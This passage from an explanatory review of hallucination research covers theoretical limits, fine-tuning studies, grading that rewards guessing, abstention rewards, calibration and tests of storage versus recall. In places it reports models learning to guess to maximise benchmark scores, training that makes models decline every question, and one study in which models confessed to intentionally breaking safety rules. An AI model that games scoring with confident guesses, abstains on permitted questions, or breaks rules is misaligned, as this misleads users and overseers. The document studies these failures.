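*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) shows that in Kalai and Vempala's setting, bad calibration isn't enough for a model to avoid stating falsehoods, even though the lower bound subtracts miscalibration. The paper defines a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. All unseen statements are equally likely to be true in this setting, so if a million are unseen and at most 1,000 statements are true, each unseen statement has at most a 0.1% chance of being true. At least 99.9% of the innovation rate is then expected to fall on falsehoods, whether or not the model is calibrated.

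A model can therefore avoid errors in this setting only by never producing anything new. But the setting excludes much of what makes language models useful. It defines a fact as any statement the source could have produced, regardless of its meaning, and assumes that the model can't tell which unseen statements are more likely to be true. A model that correctly works out a sum it hasn't seen violates the second assumption.

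Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. The hallucination rate closely tracked the innovation rate, but the judges only assessed whether each output could be a review. Under this test, an incoherent string would count as a hallucination but a plausible review of an invented meal would not, so the experiment provides little evidence about factual errors.

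### An experiment with controlled repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between singletons and errors by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before, on 10,000 film records each. Each record had six fields, such as actor, title and director. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

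This agrees with the direction of the theorem but doesn't confirm its numbers. Miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate, so the lower bound rose less steeply than the singleton rate did. Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a guide and don't check it strictly, because effect sizes varied a lot between models and datasets.

They then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. The models learned faster and generated fewer false biographies when the training data had fewer singletons. They also tried making a model miscalibrated by repeating some of its training examples. In one run with a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training, and the smaller T5 model's rate of false biographies dropped by roughly 40%.

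The effect of repetition depended on its timing and on the model. Repetition at the end helped the T5 models but made the GPT-2 models worse, while repetition at the start reduced the GPT-2 models' errors by 8–10%. Repetition at both the start and the end helped neither group. Most current chatbots have the same general design as GPT-2, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to what repetition would do for them.

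The 40% is also hard to read as a gain in factuality because Miao and Kearns measured it on biographies that the model wrote unprompted. A model can improve on this measure by writing more often about the people it has seen repeatedly, without learning anything about the others. It can't switch to people it remembers better when someone asks for a particular person's birthday. When Miao and Kearns asked for specific facts, accuracy stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition, whereas a model without the repetition continued to improve slowly.

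### Why a limited memory produces confident errors

The singleton argument concerns facts that a model never saw. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, rule out unseen facts as a cause of error by assuming a closed world, where every statement outside the training set of facts counts as false. A model could then avoid all errors by accepting the facts it saw and rejecting everything else. Guo and Li prove that a model with too little memory will still make errors.

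Their starting point is a data structure called a Bloom filter. Suppose a web browser has to check addresses against a list of a million malicious sites but has no room for the full list. It can store a short code for each site and raise an alarm whenever an address matches a code. The filter never misses a listed site, but some harmless addresses match by chance. If it wrongly flags a fraction ε of them, it needs at least about

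log₂(1/ε) bits per listed site.

A false-positive rate of 1% requires 6.6 bits per site, and a rate of 0.1% requires 10. Each extra bit per site halves the rate, but no finite number of bits brings it to zero when the number of possible addresses is unlimited.

Guo and Li apply the same reasoning to a model that gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is a fact. The facts have no pattern, and false statements vastly outnumber them. Their theorem gives the least memory per fact that any such system needs:

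bits per fact ≥ KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N)

Here μ_K is the distribution of confidence scores on facts and μ_N is the distribution on non-facts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical and grows as the scores separate facts from non-facts more sharply. The inequality holds in the limit where the number of facts grows but their share of all plausible statements shrinks towards zero.

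Guo and Li measure errors by log-loss, a form of cross-entropy that heavily penalises confident mistakes. For a given amount of memory, the unique best solution gives the same high confidence to every fact and to a fraction q of the non-facts, and zero confidence to all other non-facts. Limited memory therefore makes the best system confident in some non-facts, rather than unsure about some facts. This solution takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact.

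With 5 bits per fact, q is 1/32. If this carried over to birthdays, about 11 of the 364 wrong dates for each person would have the same high confidence as the right one. Raising the threshold for answering wouldn't help, because any threshold that excluded those 11 dates would also exclude the right one.

This happens because there are so many false statements. To accept a fact and nothing else, the memory needs enough bits to distinguish it from every other plausible statement, and the more statements there are, the more bits this takes. A partial description takes fewer bits but also fits some false statements, and the system has no information to distinguish those from the fact.

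This may explain why a model repeats the same false answer on every attempt, which the singleton argument doesn't cover. The calibrated algorithm of Kalai and colleagues guesses at random about unseen birthdays, so it would usually give different dates on different attempts, as DeepSeek-V3 did. In Guo and Li's theorem, some false statements get high confidence even though the system has seen every fact. However, the theorem is about judging statements rather than writing them, so it doesn't give the rate at which a chatbot will state such falsehoods.

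The result also depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. Guo and Li have a second formula for systems that either accept or reject each statement and may reject some facts. By that formula, a system with 6.6 bits per fact could accept every fact and 1% of non-facts, or only half the facts and about one non-fact in 40,000. A system with limited memory must trade off forgetting facts against accepting non-facts, and log-loss favours accepting non-facts because the penalty for completely rejecting a fact is infinite.

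Guo and Li tested the prediction on small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They trained the transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Most non-facts got low scores, but a visible minority scored as high as the facts. In the model they examined most closely, which had one parameter per string, the scores separated facts from non-facts about 12% more than the theoretical minimum for the same losses. Giving facts more weight in training improved recall but sharply increased false acceptances.

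They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with about 2 billion parameters, on 10,000 random numbers or real book identifiers. The overhead was 14–22% across twelve runs. The fine-tuning changed only a small add-on set of parameters, which held between 0.17 and 0.27 bits of these facts per parameter, compared with about 2 bits in the small transformers. A model's size is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of its memory is used for isolated facts. Nobody has measured that share for a leading chatbot, so the theorem can't yet predict an error rate for one. The theorem does explain why consulting an outside text helps, since the facts no longer have to fit in the parameters.

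### Breadth against validity

Another line of work sets probabilities aside and studies whether a generator can produce every valid statement and no invalid ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game in which an adversary chooses a "language" (any infinite set of strings) from a known list of candidates. The adversary reveals the language's strings one by one, and each time an algorithm must reply with a string from the language that has not yet been shown. The algorithm gets no feedback on whether its replies are correct. They prove that, for any list of candidates that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes.

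This is surprising because in the same game it is often impossible to identify the language. However, the algorithm may end up generating from a very narrow part of the language. For example, suppose the candidate languages are "all integers" and, for every integer a, "all integers from a upwards", and the adversary has shown the numbers from −5 to 100. An algorithm that always replies with a number larger than any shown so far will never be wrong, but it will also never produce −6, even if the language contains all integers.

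An algorithm designed for full coverage must at some point either include or exclude the numbers below −5. If the language is "from −5 upwards", including any of them is an error. But the adversary can wait until the algorithm settles on "from −5 upwards", reveal −6, wait for it to settle again, reveal −7, and so on forever. The language would then be "all integers", and the algorithm's answer would have been too narrow infinitely many times.

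Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, generalise this to random training samples. They require the set of strings a generator can produce to come to match the unseen part of the language exactly as the sample grows. They prove that no token-by-token generator can achieve this when the list of candidates makes identification impossible. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently reached similar negative results.

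Whether a generator can avoid errors depends on how much breadth is required, meaning how much of the language it must cover. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) found a conflict between breadth and avoiding errors under every formal definition of breadth that earlier work had considered. But *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) proved that an algorithm can eventually avoid errors while covering a positive fraction of the language. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) still treats how broad a valid generator can be as a central question.

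Examples of invalid strings also change the result. In the integer game, an algorithm could produce all integers until it saw one labelled invalid, then correct itself. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, with such examples, an algorithm can achieve both full breadth and validity for every countable list of candidates. They suggest that post-training feedback could provide such examples.

These theorems have limited bearing on the false birthdays. They concern which strings a generator can produce, not how often it produces them, so a generator fails if it gives even one invalid string a probability of one in a trillion. As Kalai and Vempala note, most language models give every string some positive probability, so their error rate is trivially nonzero. People who want a birthday also don't need a system capable of stating every truth. The breadth results are more relevant to building a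 general model that can write anything valid than to answering any particular question.

### The computability argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the most sweeping claim. It assumes that every question has exactly one correct output, given by a computable function f. It defines a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, the model's output differs from f's on at least one question.

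The proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinities are larger than others. The models can be listed as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, with a separate entry for each stage of training, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. If the correct answer to s₀ is defined to differ from h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ to differ from h₁'s, and so on, then every model is wrong about at least one question. More training doesn't help, because the later stages are on the list too.

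A variation makes the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Model h₅ is then wrong about s₅ and every later question, so each model makes infinitely many errors. Since a single computable model can be treated as a list of one, Xu and colleagues conclude that for every such model there is some f on which it hallucinates. They argue that the conclusion also applies to real systems because this formal world is part of the real one.

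The argument needs no assumption about architecture or data because it chooses the "truth" to contradict the models. Nothing suggests that real facts, such as birthdays or dissertation titles, are arranged this way. The argument also gives no error rate for the questions people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which there is a single set of correct answers that every model gets wrong on infinitely many questions. It also proves that the probability of meeting such a question can be made arbitrarily small, given enough good training data and suitable algorithms. Both results can hold because an infinite set of questions can still be a tiny share of what users ask.

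### Are these errors inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues answer claims that hallucination is inevitable with a simple counterexample, a system that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. If the database is correct, this system never states a falsehood.

None of the arguments applies to the system, each for a different reason. The system abstains far more often than people do in writing, which makes it miscalibrated as a predictor of text, so the singleton bound doesn't constrain it. Its database has enough memory to store every entry exactly, which removes the pressure Guo and Li describe. And it isn't meant to cover all valid statements.

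Xu and colleagues' theorem still applies to a model that answers "I don't know", but only because they define hallucination as any output other than the correct answer. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that an abstention is not a wrong answer in the ordinary sense, even though it differs from the correct one. If models are allowed to abstain, the diagonal argument shows only that no model can answer every question correctly, not that every model must state falsehoods.

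Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Even that claim depends on the conditions of their theorem, including a small δ and facts that the model can't infer. Kalai's coauthor Santosh Vempala said in a 2025 talk that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

The counterexample proves that an error-free chatbot is possible but gives little indication of how useful one could be. Unlike a database, which can check whether it has an entry for a question, a language model has no list of what it knows. If it abstains when it is least confident, it also withholds some correct answers. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, the share of correct answers lost fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, well above what they found for any current method on questions that depend on knowledge. This is a finding about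 existing models, not a theorem, so better confidence scores could overturn it.

The proofs also leave some familiar errors unexplained. Most assume that the training data is true, so they don't cover myths that a model repeats from the web. Kalai and colleagues mention this cause but don't treat it formally. The proofs also don't explain why a model answers a question wrongly in one wording and correctly in another. The singleton bound describes base models, not finished assistants, so it doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered instead of abstaining when asked for Kalai's birthday. Kalai and colleagues attribute that to the tests developers use, most of which give no credit for "I don't know".

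## Training experiments: new facts, rewards for guessing and longer reasoning

Researchers can investigate why a fully trained assistant states a false birthday instead of abstaining by training copies of a model in different ways and comparing their answers. They have varied the facts in the fine-tuning data, the reward for abstaining, and the use of thinking (the text a model generates before its final answer).

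### Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know

Fine-tuning data often contains facts that the base model never learned, because people or other models wrote the example answers. Several researchers suspected that training on such answers teaches a model to state things it doesn't know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, one of Google's base models.

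The researchers first had to find out which facts the model knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and, for each set, collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. If none of the 170 answers to a question was right, they labelled the fact unknown. About 36% of the facts in their question set were unknown by this test. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the resulting models on questions about other facts.

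The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving those facts out made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model reproduced every training answer, but it did worse on the test. A simple formula described test accuracy well across all the runs:

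accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has fitted so far, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4 points, which matches the fall from 43.0% to 38.8% that Gekhman and colleagues observed. In a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy fell even on the facts it had known best, from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% after 50 passes.

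When the researchers replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know", further training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer, which stayed at 61.8%. But the model answered only 58.7% of the test questions at the early peak. It therefore got about 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% and 57% for the ordinary version.

### Forgetting or learning to guess

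Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had learned to give answers that its existing knowledge didn't support. Their evidence was that accuracy also fell on kinds of questions absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, training on where places are could reduce accuracy on questions about who founded a company.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) proposed that new facts instead interfere with old ones. They repeated the experiment on three open models, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained it on known facts alone, accuracy stayed stable.

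To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers taught the model that invented places lie in real countries. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If fine-tuning only taught the model to answer regardless of what it knows, both sets should lower its accuracy on real places equally. Training on a million name-like places cut that accuracy by 39 points, while training on a million codes cut it by at most 4.

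The harm also increased with the new names' similarity to real cities. The researchers made two intermediate kinds of name and measured how closely the untrained model's internal representation of each kind resembled those of real cities. As the average similarity rose from 0.45 to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, the loss after 10,000 new facts rose from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3. Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a model of memory in which each subject has a vector, and training attaches an answer to that vector. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece then also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the two vectors. After enough such changes, "Greece" scores higher than "Italy" for Milan.

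This explanation suggested a remedy. The researchers saved a copy of the model after one pass through known facts. During further training, they penalised the model whenever its output probabilities drifted from the copy's. Accuracy on old facts fell by 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Penalising changes to the model's parameters worked much less well. In a more realistic test on 15,000 general instructions, the same remedy reduced the drop in accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7.

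The experiment is strong evidence that interference causes much of the damage, though it doesn't rule out that models also learn to guess. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model had previously answered reliably, so they didn't measure whether it became more willing to answer questions it had never been able to answer. Their questions about invented places were also all of one kind, whereas the damage in the earlier study spread from one kind of question to another. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuned models, faced with unfamiliar questions, imitated the responses that training had paired with unknown facts. That would explain why "I don't know" labels made models abstain more often.

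Learning new facts can also make an existing estimator of what a model knows less accurate. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) trained an add-on to predict whether a model would answer correctly. It reached an AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for three other estimators. As the model learned new facts over three rounds, an add-on trained only in the first round fell from 0.798 to 0.754, while one retrained each round stayed at about 0.80.

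Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, took the opposite approach and kept most facts out of the model. They replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the pretraining text with placeholders, and trained matching models on the original text for comparison. The models trained on placeholders had no names to attach facts to. Their accuracy was close to chance without a source text, so the method is of no use to someone who wants answers from memory. But when the researchers supplied passages from Wikipedia, one of these models did better than its ordinary counterpart on a set of real search queries. It was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 35.7%, and abstained on 19% of the questions, compared with 11%, although it had not been rewarded for abstaining.

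### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that this explains why assistants keep guessing after post-training. The proof takes one line. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

for answering, and 0 for abstaining. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday with a 1-in-365 chance. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits it doesn't know.

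Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, on subjects from graduate-level science to software repair. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses on a ten-point scale, but under its grading instructions an abstention could still score lower than a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. The comparison is an example of what accuracy scores don't show. The first three columns of numbers are OpenAI's, and the last two show the same results with penalties applied.

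| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it made almost three times as many errors. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. The models differ in more than their willingness to abstain, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference. It does show that a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank these two models in the wrong order for anyone who wants to avoid errors.

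Kalai and colleagues think benchmarks affect models even when nobody trains on them directly, because developers use the scores to choose data, architectures and training methods. This is plausible, but training experiments can't test it because they show only how a model responds to a reward, not how companies make decisions.

### Penalties for errors and confidence targets

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose the evaluator wants answers only when the model has more than a probability t of being right. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

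p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t, so answering is worthwhile only if p is above t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The first version of the paper, from September 2025, misprints the penalty at 75% as 2, and one sentence has the model abstain when its confidence is above the target instead of below it. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 corrects both errors. It also describes an equivalent scheme that is easier to explain, in which errors score zero and an abstention earns t points. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, answering makes sense only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

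Many school exams have penalized wrong answers, and so have earlier tests for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties and state them in each question. Without a stated penalty, a model cannot adjust its caution to the scoring, so the level its developer chose will suit some tests and not others.

They tested this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave under a safeguard, in which it answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the penalty stated, it improved every model's score at all four thresholds. At a threshold of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the safeguard was instead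 to pick the better of the two answers.

All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right. This experiment changed the prompt and the grading, not the training.

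### Rewarding abstention in reinforcement learning

*TruthRL* (2025) directly tested how the reward affects training. A model writes several responses to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the model writes two responses, "I don't know" and a wrong date. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, both score zero and the model learns nothing from them. If a third response happens to be right, training makes both of the others less likely. Training with this reward can therefore only make abstention less likely, and in the experiment abstention quickly fell to almost zero.

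Models trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error continued to abstain on some questions. This is the clearest evidence for part of the incentive argument, since changing only the reward determined whether models stopped abstaining.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave the same reward for abstaining as for answering correctly. A model could earn the maximum by never answering, so the method also penalized drifting too far from the original model. After training, the model mostly abstained on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Accuracy on the questions it still attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and from 49.4% to 60.9% on a set of hard science questions.

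The size of the reward for declining to answer matters a great deal. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions with different rewards for "I don't know". With a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of all questions, but it declined 41% and answered only about 49% correctly. With the same reward, Granite-3.3-2B declined every question. On open-ended questions, the method failed because the models so rarely wrote "I don't know" to begin with that training had almost no examples to reward.

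*KARL* (2026) explains how a model can end up declining everything. Many groups of responses contain only errors and abstentions, especially early in training, and each such group makes abstention more likely. Once every response in a group is an abstention, they all get the same score, so the group provides no training signal, even for questions the model would have answered correctly. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives related failures mathematically and presents them as a caveat to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend, since a grading rule can make the right behaviour optimal without training ever reaching it.

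Researchers have also struggled to train one model to follow whatever confidence threshold the user states. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier attempt varied the threshold during training and adjusted the reward to match, but the model's hallucination rate hardly changed from one threshold to another. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of trivia questions the model answered by only 2.0 percentage points. The share fell by 2.2 points for a control model whose reward did not depend on the threshold, so the small drop seems to come from the wording of the prompt rather than the training.

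### Rewarding accurate confidence

An alternative is to have the model always answer but also state its confidence, and to reward it for getting both right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions such as a 70% chance of rain. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence scores −0.81.

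If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward peaks at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting that answer's actual chance of being right. An obviously wrong answer given with a confidence of zero scores 0, so the model gains nothing from it. Some other ways to grade confidence lack this property. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would score higher by giving deliberate nonsense with a confidence of zero.

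This reward is closely related to penalties for errors. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) treats a stated confidence of q as a decision to answer at every threshold below q and abstain at every threshold above it, then takes a weighted average of the scores. If each threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), the average is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

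Researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, to think before answering. The training questions did not test memory, because they came with passages, some of which lacked the necessary information. But the researchers also tested the models on six other tasks, which included two sets of closed-book factual questions that do test memory.

| Model | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
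|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Including confidence in the reward lowered accuracy on the training task by less than a point and almost eliminated miscalibration there, but much of the miscalibration remained on the other tasks. An AUROC of 0.68 is clearly better than guessing, but someone who used the stated confidence to filter out errors would still lose many right answers. The model answers every question, so the user has to decide which answers to trust.

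### Calibration and longer reasoning

Post-training can make a model's calibration worse, as Nakkiran and colleagues found for models trained on preferences. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that calibration was good before reinforcement learning and worse after it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes some overconfidence to human raters, who often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones. A grader trained on their ratings passes that preference on to the model.

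Results on calibration depend on which kind of confidence researchers measure. Base models are usually well calibrated when confidence is measured by how often repeated samples agree, but the base model in Damani and colleagues' experiment had a calibration error of 0.53 when it had to state its confidence as a number. Post-training can make a model's probabilities less reliable while teaching it to state its confidence more accurately. Kalai and colleagues note that some loss of calibration is desirable, because an assistant should abstain more often than the writers of its training text did.

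Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning for reasoning makes confident errors more common. Damani and colleagues cite studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than base models and were worse calibrated, particularly when the reward depended only on correctness. Yona and colleagues cite similar findings, including that reasoning models were worse at declining to answer, and suggest that the training favours completing a line of reasoning over giving up. They also cite work in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than its predecessors, especially when reasoning.

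The reward may explain part of the conflict. Both of Damani and colleagues' trained models learned to think before answering, yet on other tasks the one trained with a right-or-wrong reward had more than twice the calibration error of the other. Its answers on those tasks were about as accurate as the base model's, but its stated confidence had become less accurate. The comparison between the two trained models is imperfect, because only the better-calibrated one had practised stating its confidence during training. OpenAI's two small models provide similar evidence, since both think before answering but their error rates on SimpleQA were 26% and 75%. Thinking can also help a model recall a fact, which would reduce errors whatever the reward.

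### Errors without any sign of doubt

The incentive argument explains why a model might answer when it is unsure, but at least one model, GPT-4o, behaves as if errors were penalised. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) let GPT-4o abstain without telling it how confident it should be before answering. Its choices closely followed a confidence score computed from its output probabilities, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. That threshold would be expected if a correct answer earned one point, an error lost 3.3 and abstaining scored zero. Right-or-wrong grading would favour answering at any confidence, so something in GPT-4o's training must have counteracted that incentive.

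The argument is weaker for errors that a model makes with high confidence. If a model gives the same wrong birthday in 95% of its samples, and this agreement is its only signal of uncertainty, even a penalty of 9 gives it no reason to abstain. The error might come from interference between similar names or from a myth in the training text. A different reward could help only if some other signal in the model distinguished this answer from true ones. Incentives alone are also unlikely to explain the negative scores of the four leading models, because the prompt stated the exact penalty for an error. Either the models' confidence was too high or they failed to act on it, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

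Yona and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Joglekar and colleagues in which training could make models confess to intentional violations of safety rules, but the ability didn't carry over to hallucinations. They conclude that a model can't report an error that it can't detect. This fits the view that a false answer from memory is usually not a lie. A model that broke a rule has a record of what it did in its own text, but it may have nothing to compare a wrong date with. The result is some evidence against the idea that hallucination is only a matter of incentives, though a different kind of training might still succeed.

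None of these experiments tested whether users would accept more abstention, though raters' preference for confident answers suggests some resistance. Yona and colleagues argue that companies are often unwilling to withhold so many correct answers, so most leading models seldom refuse. OpenAI's guidelines rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but Kalai and colleagues point out that they don't specify by how much. A wrong guess about an acronym usually does little harm, while a wrong figure for the number of people a lift can carry could be dangerous, so no single confidence threshold for answering suits both questions. Models trained to adjust their threshold on request have so far barely done so.

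## Tests of whether a fact is missing or only hard to recall

When a model answers falsely from memory, it may not have learned the fact in training, or it may have learned the fact but failed to recall it for that question. Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the answer in the numbers it computes, but developers of leading models rarely give that access. Anyone who can question the model can still ask about the same fact in several ways. If the model answers correctly in one setting and incorrectly in another, the fact may not be missing.

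Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether facts were missing or only hard to recall, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the title, "empty shelves" refers to facts a model never stored, and "lost keys" to facts it stored but can't recall.

### Ten questions about one fact

Each fact connects two things in the order a Wikipedia article mentions them. One example from Calderon and colleagues is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A direct question asks for the thing mentioned second ("Where did Oasis play their first show?"). A reverse question asks for the thing mentioned first, here which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

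Two of the ten questions test storage. In one, the model gets the article's text up to where the club's name would appear and has to continue it. In the other, the same text is followed by the direct question. Both aim to recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in training. Four more test recall without any passage. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one version close to the article's wording and one phrased as an ordinary user might ask it. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

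The researchers collected eight responses to every question, both with and without thinking, which came to about 4.5 million responses in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself one of the 13 models, graded them. The grade for a question is

g = correct / (correct + incorrect)

so abstentions and partly right answers don't count. A model *encodes* a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage questions, without thinking. It *knows* the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions.

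If a model writes "the Boardwalk" in seven of eight attempts to continue the article, but names another club in six of eight answers to the bare question, the test counts the fact as encoded but not known. If the model passes all four recall questions once it can think first, the fact counts as recalled only with thinking. If it can't complete the article either, the fact counts as missing.

| Model | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Neither encoded nor recalled |
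|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

The small remainder in each row is mostly facts that a model didn't encode but got right with thinking. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and with thinking they still failed to recall 11% and 12%. Between the Gemma models with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, the share of missing facts fell from 85% to 23%, while the share that the model encoded but couldn't recall even with thinking rose from 13% to 32%.

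Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, since a model has to pass only one of two storage questions but all four recall questions. By that standard, GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of the facts it had encoded. It passed both direct questions for 83% of them and both reverse questions for 74%. For someone who only asks direct questions, such as where Oasis first played, recall therefore fails about half as often as it does under the four-question standard.

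Other design choices matter less. With a threshold of 0.99 instead of 0.5, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and more than 10% of facts were still recalled only with thinking. A second grading model agreed with the first on 98.2% of a sample of responses.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

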